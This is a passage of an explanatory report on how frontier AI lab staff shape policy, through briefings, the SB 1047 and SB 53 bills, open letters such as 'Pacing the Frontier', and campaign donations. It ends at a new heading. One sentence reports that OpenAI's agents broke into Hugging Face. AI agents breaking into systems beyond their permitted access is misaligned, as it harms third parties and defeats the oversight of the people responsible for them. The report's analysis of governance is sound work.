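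After the amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill, but some of the ideas reappeared in SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report critical incidents, the period Anthropic had asked for, and relies heavily on published safety plans. It creates no new liability for harm, although Anthropic had presented liability as the reason companies could safely have so much freedom over their plans. Developers therefore got much of that freedom without the new liability. The two letters contain no evidence that Anthropic asked for this outcome, and the similarities between its requests and SB 53 don't show who proposed the law's wording.

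### What interviews and public comments reveal

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts were congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers promised anonymity and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

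| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | What lab staff may do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Shape which risks and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meet legislators and brief their aides |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund university research or collaborate on it |
| Information management | 9 | Choose what to disclose about a model |
| Status | 7 | Lend a company's position their prestige as experts |
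| Media capture | 7 | Sponsor articles or host events with news outlets |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Give money, or offer officials speaking engagements |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slow down a standards body |
| Information overload | 1 | Send officials more than they can read |

The experts' worries fit Kwak's account better than Wagner's or Stigler's. Only one expert brought up information overload, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. Most feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Most also thought that companies had not yet captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about how much influence companies had.

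These counts measure what experts had in mind, which may differ from what changes laws. A channel that works well in private could get few mentions, and the interviewers spoke to no current lab staff, who might have described it. The ranking may also be out of date, since donations would probably come up in more than four interviews now that AI super PACs have spent heavily on the 2026 elections.

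*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searched news coverage of major AI events for evidence of industry influence. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and compared the companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are better evidence of what companies tried than of whether they succeeded.

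Public consultations leave a fuller record. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 consultations on AI by 10 US federal agencies. They removed supplementary attachments, duplicates from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, leaving 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and measured its accuracy against comments they had annotated by hand. They then compared businesses with other commenters, adjusting for comment length.

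Companies' comments contained less technical evidence than those of other commenters, which counts against the idea that companies were overwhelming agencies with it. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with nine or ten for one from a university or a civil society organisation. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, which suggests that companies leave some of the legal argument to the groups that represent them.

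Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other commenters did, but they found no reliable difference. More than half of the commenters cited themselves, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Ten of the 38 were businesses and 13 were civil society organisations. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

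Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This finding only partly tests Wagner's account. She was concerned about the total amount of material, and adjusting for length removes much of that from the comparison. Counting citations also misses unpublished knowledge. A lab engineer who describes an internal test in detail may tell the agency more than a professor with 20 references, but by this measure her comment would seem to contain no evidence. The 709 business comments also came from companies of all kinds, so they are weak evidence about frontier labs in particular.

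It is also unclear how much the comments affect final rules. Tran and colleagues review earlier research that found well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence. But a study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies that can brief officials privately may also leave their best arguments out of public comments.

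### Whether safety warnings serve the labs

When lab staff tell legislators that AI could cause a catastrophe, critics ask what their employers stand to gain. One answer, Stigler's, is that fear of AI will produce rules that only large companies can afford to follow. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from late September, gives two others. One is that the companies wanted to look like cautious market leaders just when they needed capital before going public. The other, from Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, is that warnings about future dangers drew attention away from present ones, such as militaries' use of AI systems to kill people.

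Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, criticize the labs' safety work more than their warnings. They argue that voluntary safety policies and model evaluations steer lawmakers towards self-regulation and away from stricter rules. Companies describe evaluations as rigorous when they defend their own policies, but as too immature to write into law when they discuss binding rules. In Yew and Judge's view, the safety work can protect the public and hold off regulation at the same time.

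Anthropic's August 2024 letter to Newsom, one of their examples, partly supports their case. The company called AI safety a "nascent field" when arguing against prescriptive rules. But it also said that the market was unlikely to deal well with catastrophic risks on its own, and it leaned towards supporting the amended bill. The voluntary policies gave legislators something to make compulsory in SB 53, but may also have limited what lawmakers thought of requiring.

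There is little evidence for the claim that labs want rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and the AI Now Institute observes that large parts of the industry fought even this narrow bill. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. It adds that other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers and media companies, might also try to capture a regulator. In 2024, Anthropic asked for changes that would have let the state raise the threshold at which SB 1047 applied, so that it covered fewer companies, whereas a company trying to burden small rivals would have asked for it to cover more.

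Rules can still favour one large lab over another. A former congressional aide told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want laws that copy what they already do, because compliance then costs them little and competitors have to catch up. Anthropic already had a published safety policy in 2024 and complained to Newsom that some companies had none. It therefore had a commercial reason to support compulsory safety plans, in addition to any concern about catastrophes.

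The approaching share sales may explain why executives were so vocal in September 2026, but not why they hold these views. Anthropic was describing catastrophic risks to legislators more than two years before its listing. The motive also doesn't explain why some OpenAI staff supported SB 1047, which their employer opposed.

Evidence on whether warnings distract people from present harms is limited. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophes, but not less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments tested ordinary readers, so Shoker's objection could still hold for a legislature, which has a fixed number of hearing days.

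A warning from a lab with a self-interested motive can still be true, but it is weaker evidence. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a lab would warn her about 90% of dangerous models. If a lab with nothing to gain would also warn her about 10% of safe models, its warning should raise her estimate to 50%. If a lab that profits from alarm would warn her about 60% of safe models, its warning should raise her estimate only to about 14%. Even a warning from a lab that always issued one should leave her estimate at 10%, not lower it. She would do better to ask for test results that outsiders can repeat, because their value depends much less on why the lab produced them.

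### Getting advice from elsewhere

Governments can hire their own technical staff. Wei and colleagues consider such hiring urgent for both government and civil society. The United States already has a small body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that evaluates some of the labs' models. Its staff can tell a legislator whether a lab's claim is plausible, if politicians let them. The Trump administration renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in 2025, when the commerce secretary said its standards would no longer limit innovators, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Britain's equivalent often keeps its results secret for security and intellectual property reasons, according to Yew and Judge, so lawmakers can't always use its findings.

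Who pays for the staff matters too. Technology companies have funded technical posts in congressional offices. A former aide told Wei and colleagues that more expertise makes an office less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. This could be because the experts spot bad ideas or because they bring the industry's assumptions with them. Public funding would remove one reason to suspect the second explanation.

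Cooling-off periods restrict what people may do after they leave a government job. US law already stops senior congressional staff from lobbying their former colleagues for a year, but they can join a lab immediately and advise its lobbyists. A longer and broader ban would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also make recruitment harder. At OpenAI's average stock pay of about $1.5 million a year, a researcher who served in government and then had to stay away from labs for two years could lose $3 million on top of the pay she gave up while serving. A narrower rule, barring former officials from lobbying on matters they had handled, would probably deter fewer good candidates.

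Inviting outside experts to hearings is cheap and quick, but many of them have ties to industry. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that most academic computer scientists have worked for a big technology company or received money from one, and that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent proposal for science-based AI policy had not disclosed their links to for-profit companies. Academics who study large models also often depend on companies for computing power. Disclosure and funding from outside the labs would both help a committee choose its witnesses, although experiments on biased judgment have shown that disclosure has limits.

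A committee can get answers to some questions from people who aren't experts on frontier models. When Anthropic said that a 72-hour reporting deadline would distract its staff in an emergency, legislators could have asked companies that already worked under one. European data protection law had, for six years, generally required firms to report breaches of personal data within 72 hours.

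## Open letters by staff

Open letters show the public what lab staff say and how many colleagues agree, which private briefings to legislators do not. The signatories' names usually matter more than the text. Most letters are too short to help anyone draft a law, whereas staff can explain a clause in detail in a private briefing.

### What a letter can do

Legislators can learn from an open letter that people inside a company hold a view its lobbyists don't express. In 2024, OpenAI objected to SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, without indicating that some of its engineers wanted the governor to sign it.

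Staff also learn from open letters what their colleagues think. An engineer who worries about her employer's models may assume that her colleagues don't, because they keep as quiet as she does. When the names of a letter's signatories are published, staff can see who shares their worry, and each reader knows that the others have seen the list too. Economists call this common knowledge. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest letter by lab staff so far, because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

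The number of people who sign can depend on a few early signers. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In a group of 100 employees, suppose one will sign whatever the others do, another once there is one name, another once there are two, and so on up to someone who waits for 99. All 100 end up signing. But if the employee who was waiting for one name waits for two instead, only one person signs, although opinion among the staff has hardly changed.

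A short list of signatures is poor evidence that few people agree. Organisers can encourage more people to sign by collecting names privately, publishing them together and putting famous people at the top. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 names when it appeared on 28 July 2026. More than a hundred others then signed in a single day, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. A long list also makes retaliation against any one signer less likely.

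### Why a costly signature is stronger evidence

The economist Michael Spence argued in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a degree can be evidence of a person's ability even if the course taught nothing useful. Able people find studying easier, so they are more likely to think a degree worth the effort. In the same way, if an employee could lose her job for signing an open letter, her signature is evidence of strong belief, because people who only mildly agree won't think it worth the risk.

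Suppose that half of a lab's 1,000 staff firmly believe a law is necessary and the other half mildly agree. If signing an open letter for the law carries no risk, perhaps 80% of the firm believers and 40% of the others sign, so firm believers make up two-thirds of the 600 signatories. If signing puts their jobs at risk, perhaps 10% of the firm believers and 1% of the others sign. The letter then has only 55 signatories, but 91% of them are firm believers.

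Because signing can put a career at risk, each signature is stronger evidence that the signer believes the letter, but the number of signatures is a worse measure of how many people agree. Taking that risk doesn't show that the belief is correct, since people also risk their careers for mistaken ideas. The risk also varies among signers of the same letter, and former staff who now work for advocacy groups may even gain standing by signing.

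Anonymity makes signing less risky, so more of the staff who agree with a letter can sign it, and the number of signatures comes closer to actual opinion. But the lower risk also makes an anonymous signature weaker evidence of conviction. Readers also can't check that an anonymous signer exists, so a prankster, or an opponent who wants to discredit the letter, could add invented employees.

Organisers can check that anonymous signers are lab staff by asking each for a message from a work address or a photograph of a staff badge. But these checks put the signers' anonymity at some risk. The employer may be able to read messages from work accounts, and the organisers then hold a list of names that someone could leak or a court could demand. Readers also have to trust that the organisers checked properly.

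### Four letters compared

| Letter | Request | Signers | Employers' position | Risk to signers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | Labs should let staff criticise them over risks, without retaliation | 13 current and former staff | OpenAI's exit agreements restricted criticism | High | A California committee widened the protections in SB 1047; the governor vetoed the bill |
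| SB 1047 letter, September 2024 | The governor should sign the bill | 113 to about 120 current and former staff | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic leaning in favour | Substantial for the 37 at companies opposing the bill | Veto |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Limits on military use of AI | Hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff | Both companies reportedly negotiating with the Department of War | Moderate | No bill at issue |
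| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government should support work on tools for slowing AI development | 1,134 at launch, later more than 1,300 | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Low for most | A draft bill in Congress includes limits on pace; no law |

The 13 signers of "A Right to Warn" came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and six stayed anonymous, The Hill reported. The letter argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the labs accountable, but that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. It asked companies to drop agreements that forbade criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism. It also called for protection from retaliation, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Signing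 was fairly risky for anyone still employed or bound by an exit agreement, because it was itself the kind of speech the letter sought to protect.

The signers addressed the companies, but a legislature responded first. A California Assembly committee widened SB 1047's whistleblower protections soon after the letter, though the press was also exposing OpenAI's exit agreements at the time. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, but about 15 months after the letter he signed SB 53, which protects employees who reveal critical risks. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs of congressional supermajorities for protecting AI whistleblowers. The 13 signers raised the issue early, but it is unclear how much they contributed to SB 53 or to opinion in Congress.

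The SB 1047 letter made the most specific request of the four, asking Governor Gavin Newsom to sign a bill already on his desk. Counts of its signers range from 113 to about 120, depending on the date. Of these, 37, or about a third, reportedly worked at companies that opposed the bill. Their signatures are the strongest evidence of sincere belief because they went against their employers' position. The other signers had left their labs or worked for employers that weren't fighting the bill, such as Anthropic.

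Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He thus rejected the signers' central premise that the most powerful models posed the most severe risks. The letter may still have made his decision harder or encouraged him to convene the experts whose advice led to SB 53, but no public record shows that it did either.

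"We Will Not Be Divided" was mainly an attempt to create common knowledge among employees of rival companies. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, Anthropic had refused an arrangement with the Department of War, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly discussing whether to accept it instead. The signers wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Google staff had protested military work in 2018, but this time employees of competing firms signed together.

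### Scientists who opposed SB 1047

Several leading scientists publicly opposed the bill that the letter's signers supported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued on X that fears of an existential threat from AI were unfounded. He wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI and leave research and development alone. He also thought holding developers liable for what others did with their models would discourage them from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify.

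Andrew Ng, who helped found the research group Google Brain, compared an AI model to an electric motor. The same motor can power a blender or a guided bomb, and he thought it made more sense to regulate those products than the motor. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and a former chief scientist at Google Cloud, worried about how the bill would affect universities. Its testing duties wouldn't have covered them, since no university spends $100 million training a model, but academics depend on open models from companies that do.

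The worry about open models was reasonable, because a developer can't stop someone from removing the safeguards from a downloaded copy. The motor comparison is less convincing, because a motor maker can't test for every product that might contain its motor, whereas an AI developer can test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon.

LeCun's position matched his employer's, so he risked little at work by expressing it, which makes it weak evidence of what he believed. The same is true of Anthropic staff who supported SB 1047 after their company became more favorable to it. But LeCun had dismissed fears of catastrophe for years before anyone drafted the bill, which is better evidence that he was sincere. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, supported the bill, so a legislator couldn't settle the question by deferring to the most eminent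 scientists. The opponents mostly spoke as individuals, so there is no list showing how many lab staff agreed with them.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" requests

The signers want the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The leading companies believe they may be close to this, and the signers see a real risk that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They write that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that nobody yet has the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

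The signatories did not call for a pause or for slower work on today's models, as Shivam points out in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. The statement also does not specify a deadline, a budget, a responsible agency or the level of capability at which the tools should come into use. A government could grant the request by paying for research on how to verify an agreement, without ever slowing AI development.

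This breadth helped people with different opinions sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes some of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Schulman wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that the approach would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". By contrast, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to slow the race to survive.

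The 1,300 signatures show that many staff think the option of slowing AI down should exist, but a legislator would be mistaken to read them as votes for a slowdown. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means", and that favouring pacing is much easier than defending any particular way of doing it. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was much more enthusiastic, calling the letter the most important in years, partly because he hadn't been sure that such a letter could attract this much support.

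The list included some of the most senior people in the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed with four of his co-founders. Other signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list saved on launch day, with totals by employer. Anthropic had 533 signers, nearly half of the names, while OpenAI had 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signers include a recruiter, a content producer and several people in sales, whose signatures show concern within the companies but add little technical evidence. Willison noted that the total had reached 1,324 by early August.

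### Whether a letter the employer supports is dissent

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company helped to shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed.

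About three-quarters of the launch-day signers worked at those two companies, so most were publicly agreeing with their bosses. At Anthropic, a researcher might even have attracted more attention by not signing. The 253 signers from Google and Meta had less backing from their employers, though senior scientists at both companies had also signed.

Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, stayed anonymous on a letter that top executives signed by name. Some may have disliked publicity. Others may have worried about how a future employer, an immigration official or a manager who disagreed with the chief scientist would react.

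The two companies also had commercial reasons to support the letter. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting some frontier models and releasing others, with few rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one. A company in that position could reasonably prefer international tools with known rules to decisions it couldn't predict. The executives' support would therefore make sense even if they were only mildly worried, though that doesn't make them insincere.

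Staff can still use a letter that the company endorses by reminding executives of it when lobbyists oppose a bill that would do what the signers requested. Earlier pressure from staff may also have led to the endorsement, since OpenAI's staff had spent the spring objecting to the company's political positions. People who sign the same letter can also mean different things by it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about the dangers of AI, had signed alongside its chief executive in July.

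Companies can give stronger evidence that they believe their safety statements by slowing their own work. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a delay can reduce revenue and let competitors catch up, while an executive loses almost nothing by signing a statement. But outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic would have been ready to start on time.

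### Whether a limit on every lab removes the cost of restraint

The signers' argument is an example of the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does best by competing whatever the other does, but both would do better if they could agree to stop. The figures below are assumptions about two equal labs, in arbitrary units:

| What happens | Commercial value to the lab | Expected loss from a catastrophe | Net value to the lab |
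|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs race | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| The lab slows down alone | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| Only its rival slows down | 130 | 25 | 105 |
| Both labs slow down | 90 | 10 | 80 |

If a lab's rival races, the lab gets 70 by racing and 35 by slowing down. If the rival slows down, the lab gets 105 by racing and 80 by slowing down. Both labs therefore race and get 70 each, whereas a rule that made both slow down would get them 80 each.

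Under the rule, each lab's commercial value still falls from 100 to 90. If share prices fell in proportion, an engineer with $5 million in equity would lose $500,000. The labs gain overall only because their expected loss from a catastrophe falls by more than 10. If their owners instead put that loss at 3 when both labs race and 1 when both slow down, racing would be worth 97 to each lab and slowing down together 89, so the owners would oppose the rule even though it bound their rival.

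A company's support for strict limits on everyone would therefore be fairly good evidence that it takes the danger seriously. Its support for developing tools is much weaker evidence, because it can back the research now and oppose using the tools later.

Real labs aren't equal either. A limit on the speed of progress could stop others from catching up with the leaders, so the leaders have an additional reason to favour it. Open models also complicate any limit, because one that doesn't cover models anyone can download would let part of the competition continue. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* observed that some of the same labs had championed openness days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared.

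The most common objection is that Chinese companies would take the lead if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is less likely than many people think. It estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If US labs held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have about six months' less progress to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead, but probably not eliminate it.

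If those estimates are right, a rule that bound only American companies would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of restraint. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) likewise expect domestic limits to slow China, because its companies would have less capable American systems to copy or steal. Both arguments would fail if Chinese labs became able to make the same advances on their own.

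### What Washington has done about pacing

The administration has relied on voluntary measures. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that in September the heads of six companies, including Altman and Amodei, signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors assess safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Auditors could help to verify a future limit, but hiring them doesn't slow developers down. Wiblin describes Trump as strongly opposed to pacing frontier AI development.

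Congress did little at first. In mid-September, some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that after the November elections, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and Representative Lori Trahan added disclosure and audit requirements to her FRONTIER Act for AI systems that help build new models.

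The SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, most closely matches the letter. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft by early December. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to tackle pacing directly. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. In effect, the bill could ban fully automated AI research. Most measures would take effect after 18 months, so even if the new Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028.

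It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to this draft. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, Beyer cited "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts". The letter was one of those warnings, but none of the three sponsors mentioned it. They also had many other reasons to act. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring.

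The letter's effect on the wider debate is easier to trace. Lifland and colleagues published their proposals as a response to it eight days after it appeared. Leicht used the signers' term and linked to their statement when he set out different types of pacing in November. Amodei titled two essays *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation that include a limit on how fast AI systems may improve their successors, possibly through a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build the next one. The signers had left the tools undefined, and within about four months other people had suggested several. It is not public whether the drafters of the SAFE AI Act used any of these suggestions.

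Some lawmakers think pacing is too weak a goal. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, answered Amodei's essay by promoting a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

If Trump vetoed a bill on pacing, Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and, on the latest count of seats, up to 31 Republican representatives. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor so far.

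## Political donations by staff

Lab staff who want Congress to pass an AI law can donate to candidates who would vote for it. Every signature on an open letter counts equally, but an employee with valuable shares can donate hundreds of times as much as a colleague without them.

### Three routes for the money

Federal law caps how much an employee can give directly to a candidate. In the 2026 elections the cap was $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, or $7,000 per candidate. Candidates control how they spend this money, and shortly before an election, broadcasters must sell airtime to candidates at the broadcaster's lowest rates.

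Super PACs may accept donations of any size but can't coordinate their spending with candidates, so they mostly buy their own advertisements for or against them. The super PAC Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants a single national AI law with few restrictions. It works through Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. Its largest donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded a rival network, Public First, which supports stricter rules and defends state laws. Democratic organisers set up a newer super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, with backing from tech workers.

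Employees can also give to 501(c)(4) nonprofits, which need not name their donors. These nonprofits may spend on elections as long as that isn't their main activity, and they may give to super PACs, which then report the nonprofit as the donor. Public First Action, the Public First network's nonprofit, gave nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in a single reporting period, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X gave to the nonprofit, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. No public record shows how many did or how much they gave.

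Campaigns and super PACs must tell the Federal Election Commission the name, occupation and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle. The filings are public, so journalists and donors' managers can search them for "Anthropic" or "OpenAI".

The federal filings leave out state and local races. Beale (2026), in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, reported that Anthropic employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and committees while the state's lawmakers were considering AI safety rules. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, had to search state databases to find that Brown gave $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Federal records did include his $250,000 donation to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC.

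### What staff gave

Mission Local analysed federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. Most of the donations it found supported Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, or Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Both were running for Congress. Another committee, Dream NYC, also supported Bores.

| Donors | Recipient | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Anthropic staff | Public First | $2.2 million |
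| 1 Anthropic researcher | Dream NYC | $790,000 |
| 45 Anthropic staff | Bores's campaign | $254,000 |
| 34 Anthropic staff | Wiener's campaign | about $200,000 |
| 2 OpenAI staff | Guardrails Alliance | $205,000 |
| 1 OpenAI employee | Dream NYC | $200,000 |
| 17 OpenAI staff | Wiener's campaign | $93,000 |
| 16 OpenAI staff | Bores's campaign | $86,000 |
| 1 Google DeepMind engineer | Public First | $250,000 |
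| 4 Google DeepMind staff | Wiener's campaign | $19,000 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Public First | $1 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |

Excluding those from Amodei and the Brockmans, these gifts total about $4.3 million, and at most ten people gave 85% of that. Google DeepMind is an extreme case, where one engineer gave $250,000 of the $320,000 or more that staff gave to federal races.

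The Brockmans gave nearly six times as much to Leading the Future as all the other staff in the table gave to all recipients combined. They also gave heavily to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, bringing their gifts to the two networks to $50 million. OpenAI has said that the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity and that employees who donate speak only for themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $7,000 to Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who has introduced an AI security bill.

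### Why published totals disagree

An earlier snapshot of Transformer's campaign finance tracker shows OpenAI staff giving $50,000 to Bores and $53,050 to Wiener, much less than Mission Local found. The snapshot probably predates some of the filings. It also counts contributions instead of people. The 18 contributions to Bores came from eight people, one of whom gave in five instalments. Nine people gave to Wiener, but six of them also gave to Bores, so only 11 people gave to either candidate.

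The same page gives a total of $12.6 million in "employee donations" from OpenAI, of which Greg Brockman's gift to Leading the Future makes up 99%. Nearly all of the money went to opposing strict regulation, even though the overwhelming majority of donors gave in support of it. The company total alone would mislead readers about the researchers' views.

Estimates of spending on the Bores race vary. Bloomberg reported in *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, carried by NDTV Profit, that Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million from the same two networks. WYSU (2026) put the total at more than $29 million, including spending by other AI and tech groups.

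Transfers between groups make double counting easy. If an engineer gives $100,000 to Public First, which passes it to its Democratic arm, which buys advertisements for Bores, the filings record the same money as a gift, a transfer and an expenditure. The groups' own totals can also include spending that the filings don't attribute to any candidate. This may be why Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while the tracker cited in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts only $44.4 million for the whole pro-regulation side. The tracker's total for the industry side is $27.9 million, compared with at least $54 million in the Bloomberg report.

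Gage's figures run to 6 November. Committees had until 3 December to report their gifts and spending from the last weeks of the campaign, so late donations by lab staff are missing from all these counts.

### Who the donors are

Hardly any lab staff appear in the table. If nobody gave to more than one recipient, the table would include 85 Anthropic employees besides Amodei, or 1.6% of the roughly 5,300 people the company employed in September, and 36 OpenAI employees, or 0.9% of about 4,000. The true shares for these recipients are probably lower, because many donors gave more than once.

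Donors also aren't representative of their colleagues. US law bars foreigners without permanent residence from donating in any American election, which excludes staff on work visas and most of Google DeepMind's staff in London. Recent hires don't have the money for large gifts. Zhao Li of New York University told Mission Local that the donors were "a subset of workers that have strong political opinions".

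Leading the Future already had tens of millions of dollars from investors and from Brockman, so staff who oppose regulation had less reason to give. An OpenAI engineer who agreed with Brockman, for example, could have left the funding to him. The reported figures include almost no smaller gifts to Leading the Future, but this is weak evidence that few staff share its views.

The donors seem sincere. An OpenAI researcher who gave to Bores was publicly helping a candidate whom her company's president was spending money to defeat. Anthropic staff took less risk by giving, since Amodei supported the same side. But the financial sacrifice was small for most direct donors. A $7,000 gift is less than 0.5% of the $1.5 million in stock that OpenAI staff received on average in 2025. The five Anthropic employees who funded Public First gave much more, about $440,000 each on average.

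Equity determines how much a researcher can donate, whatever it does to her judgment of risk. Someone who sold $2 million of stock in a tender offer can fund a campaign for safety laws, while an equally worried colleague whose shares haven't vested can only give a few thousand dollars. Donations therefore reflect the views of the staff who have gained most from deployment, even when the money goes to candidates who want to restrict deployment.

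### Anthropic's gifts as a company

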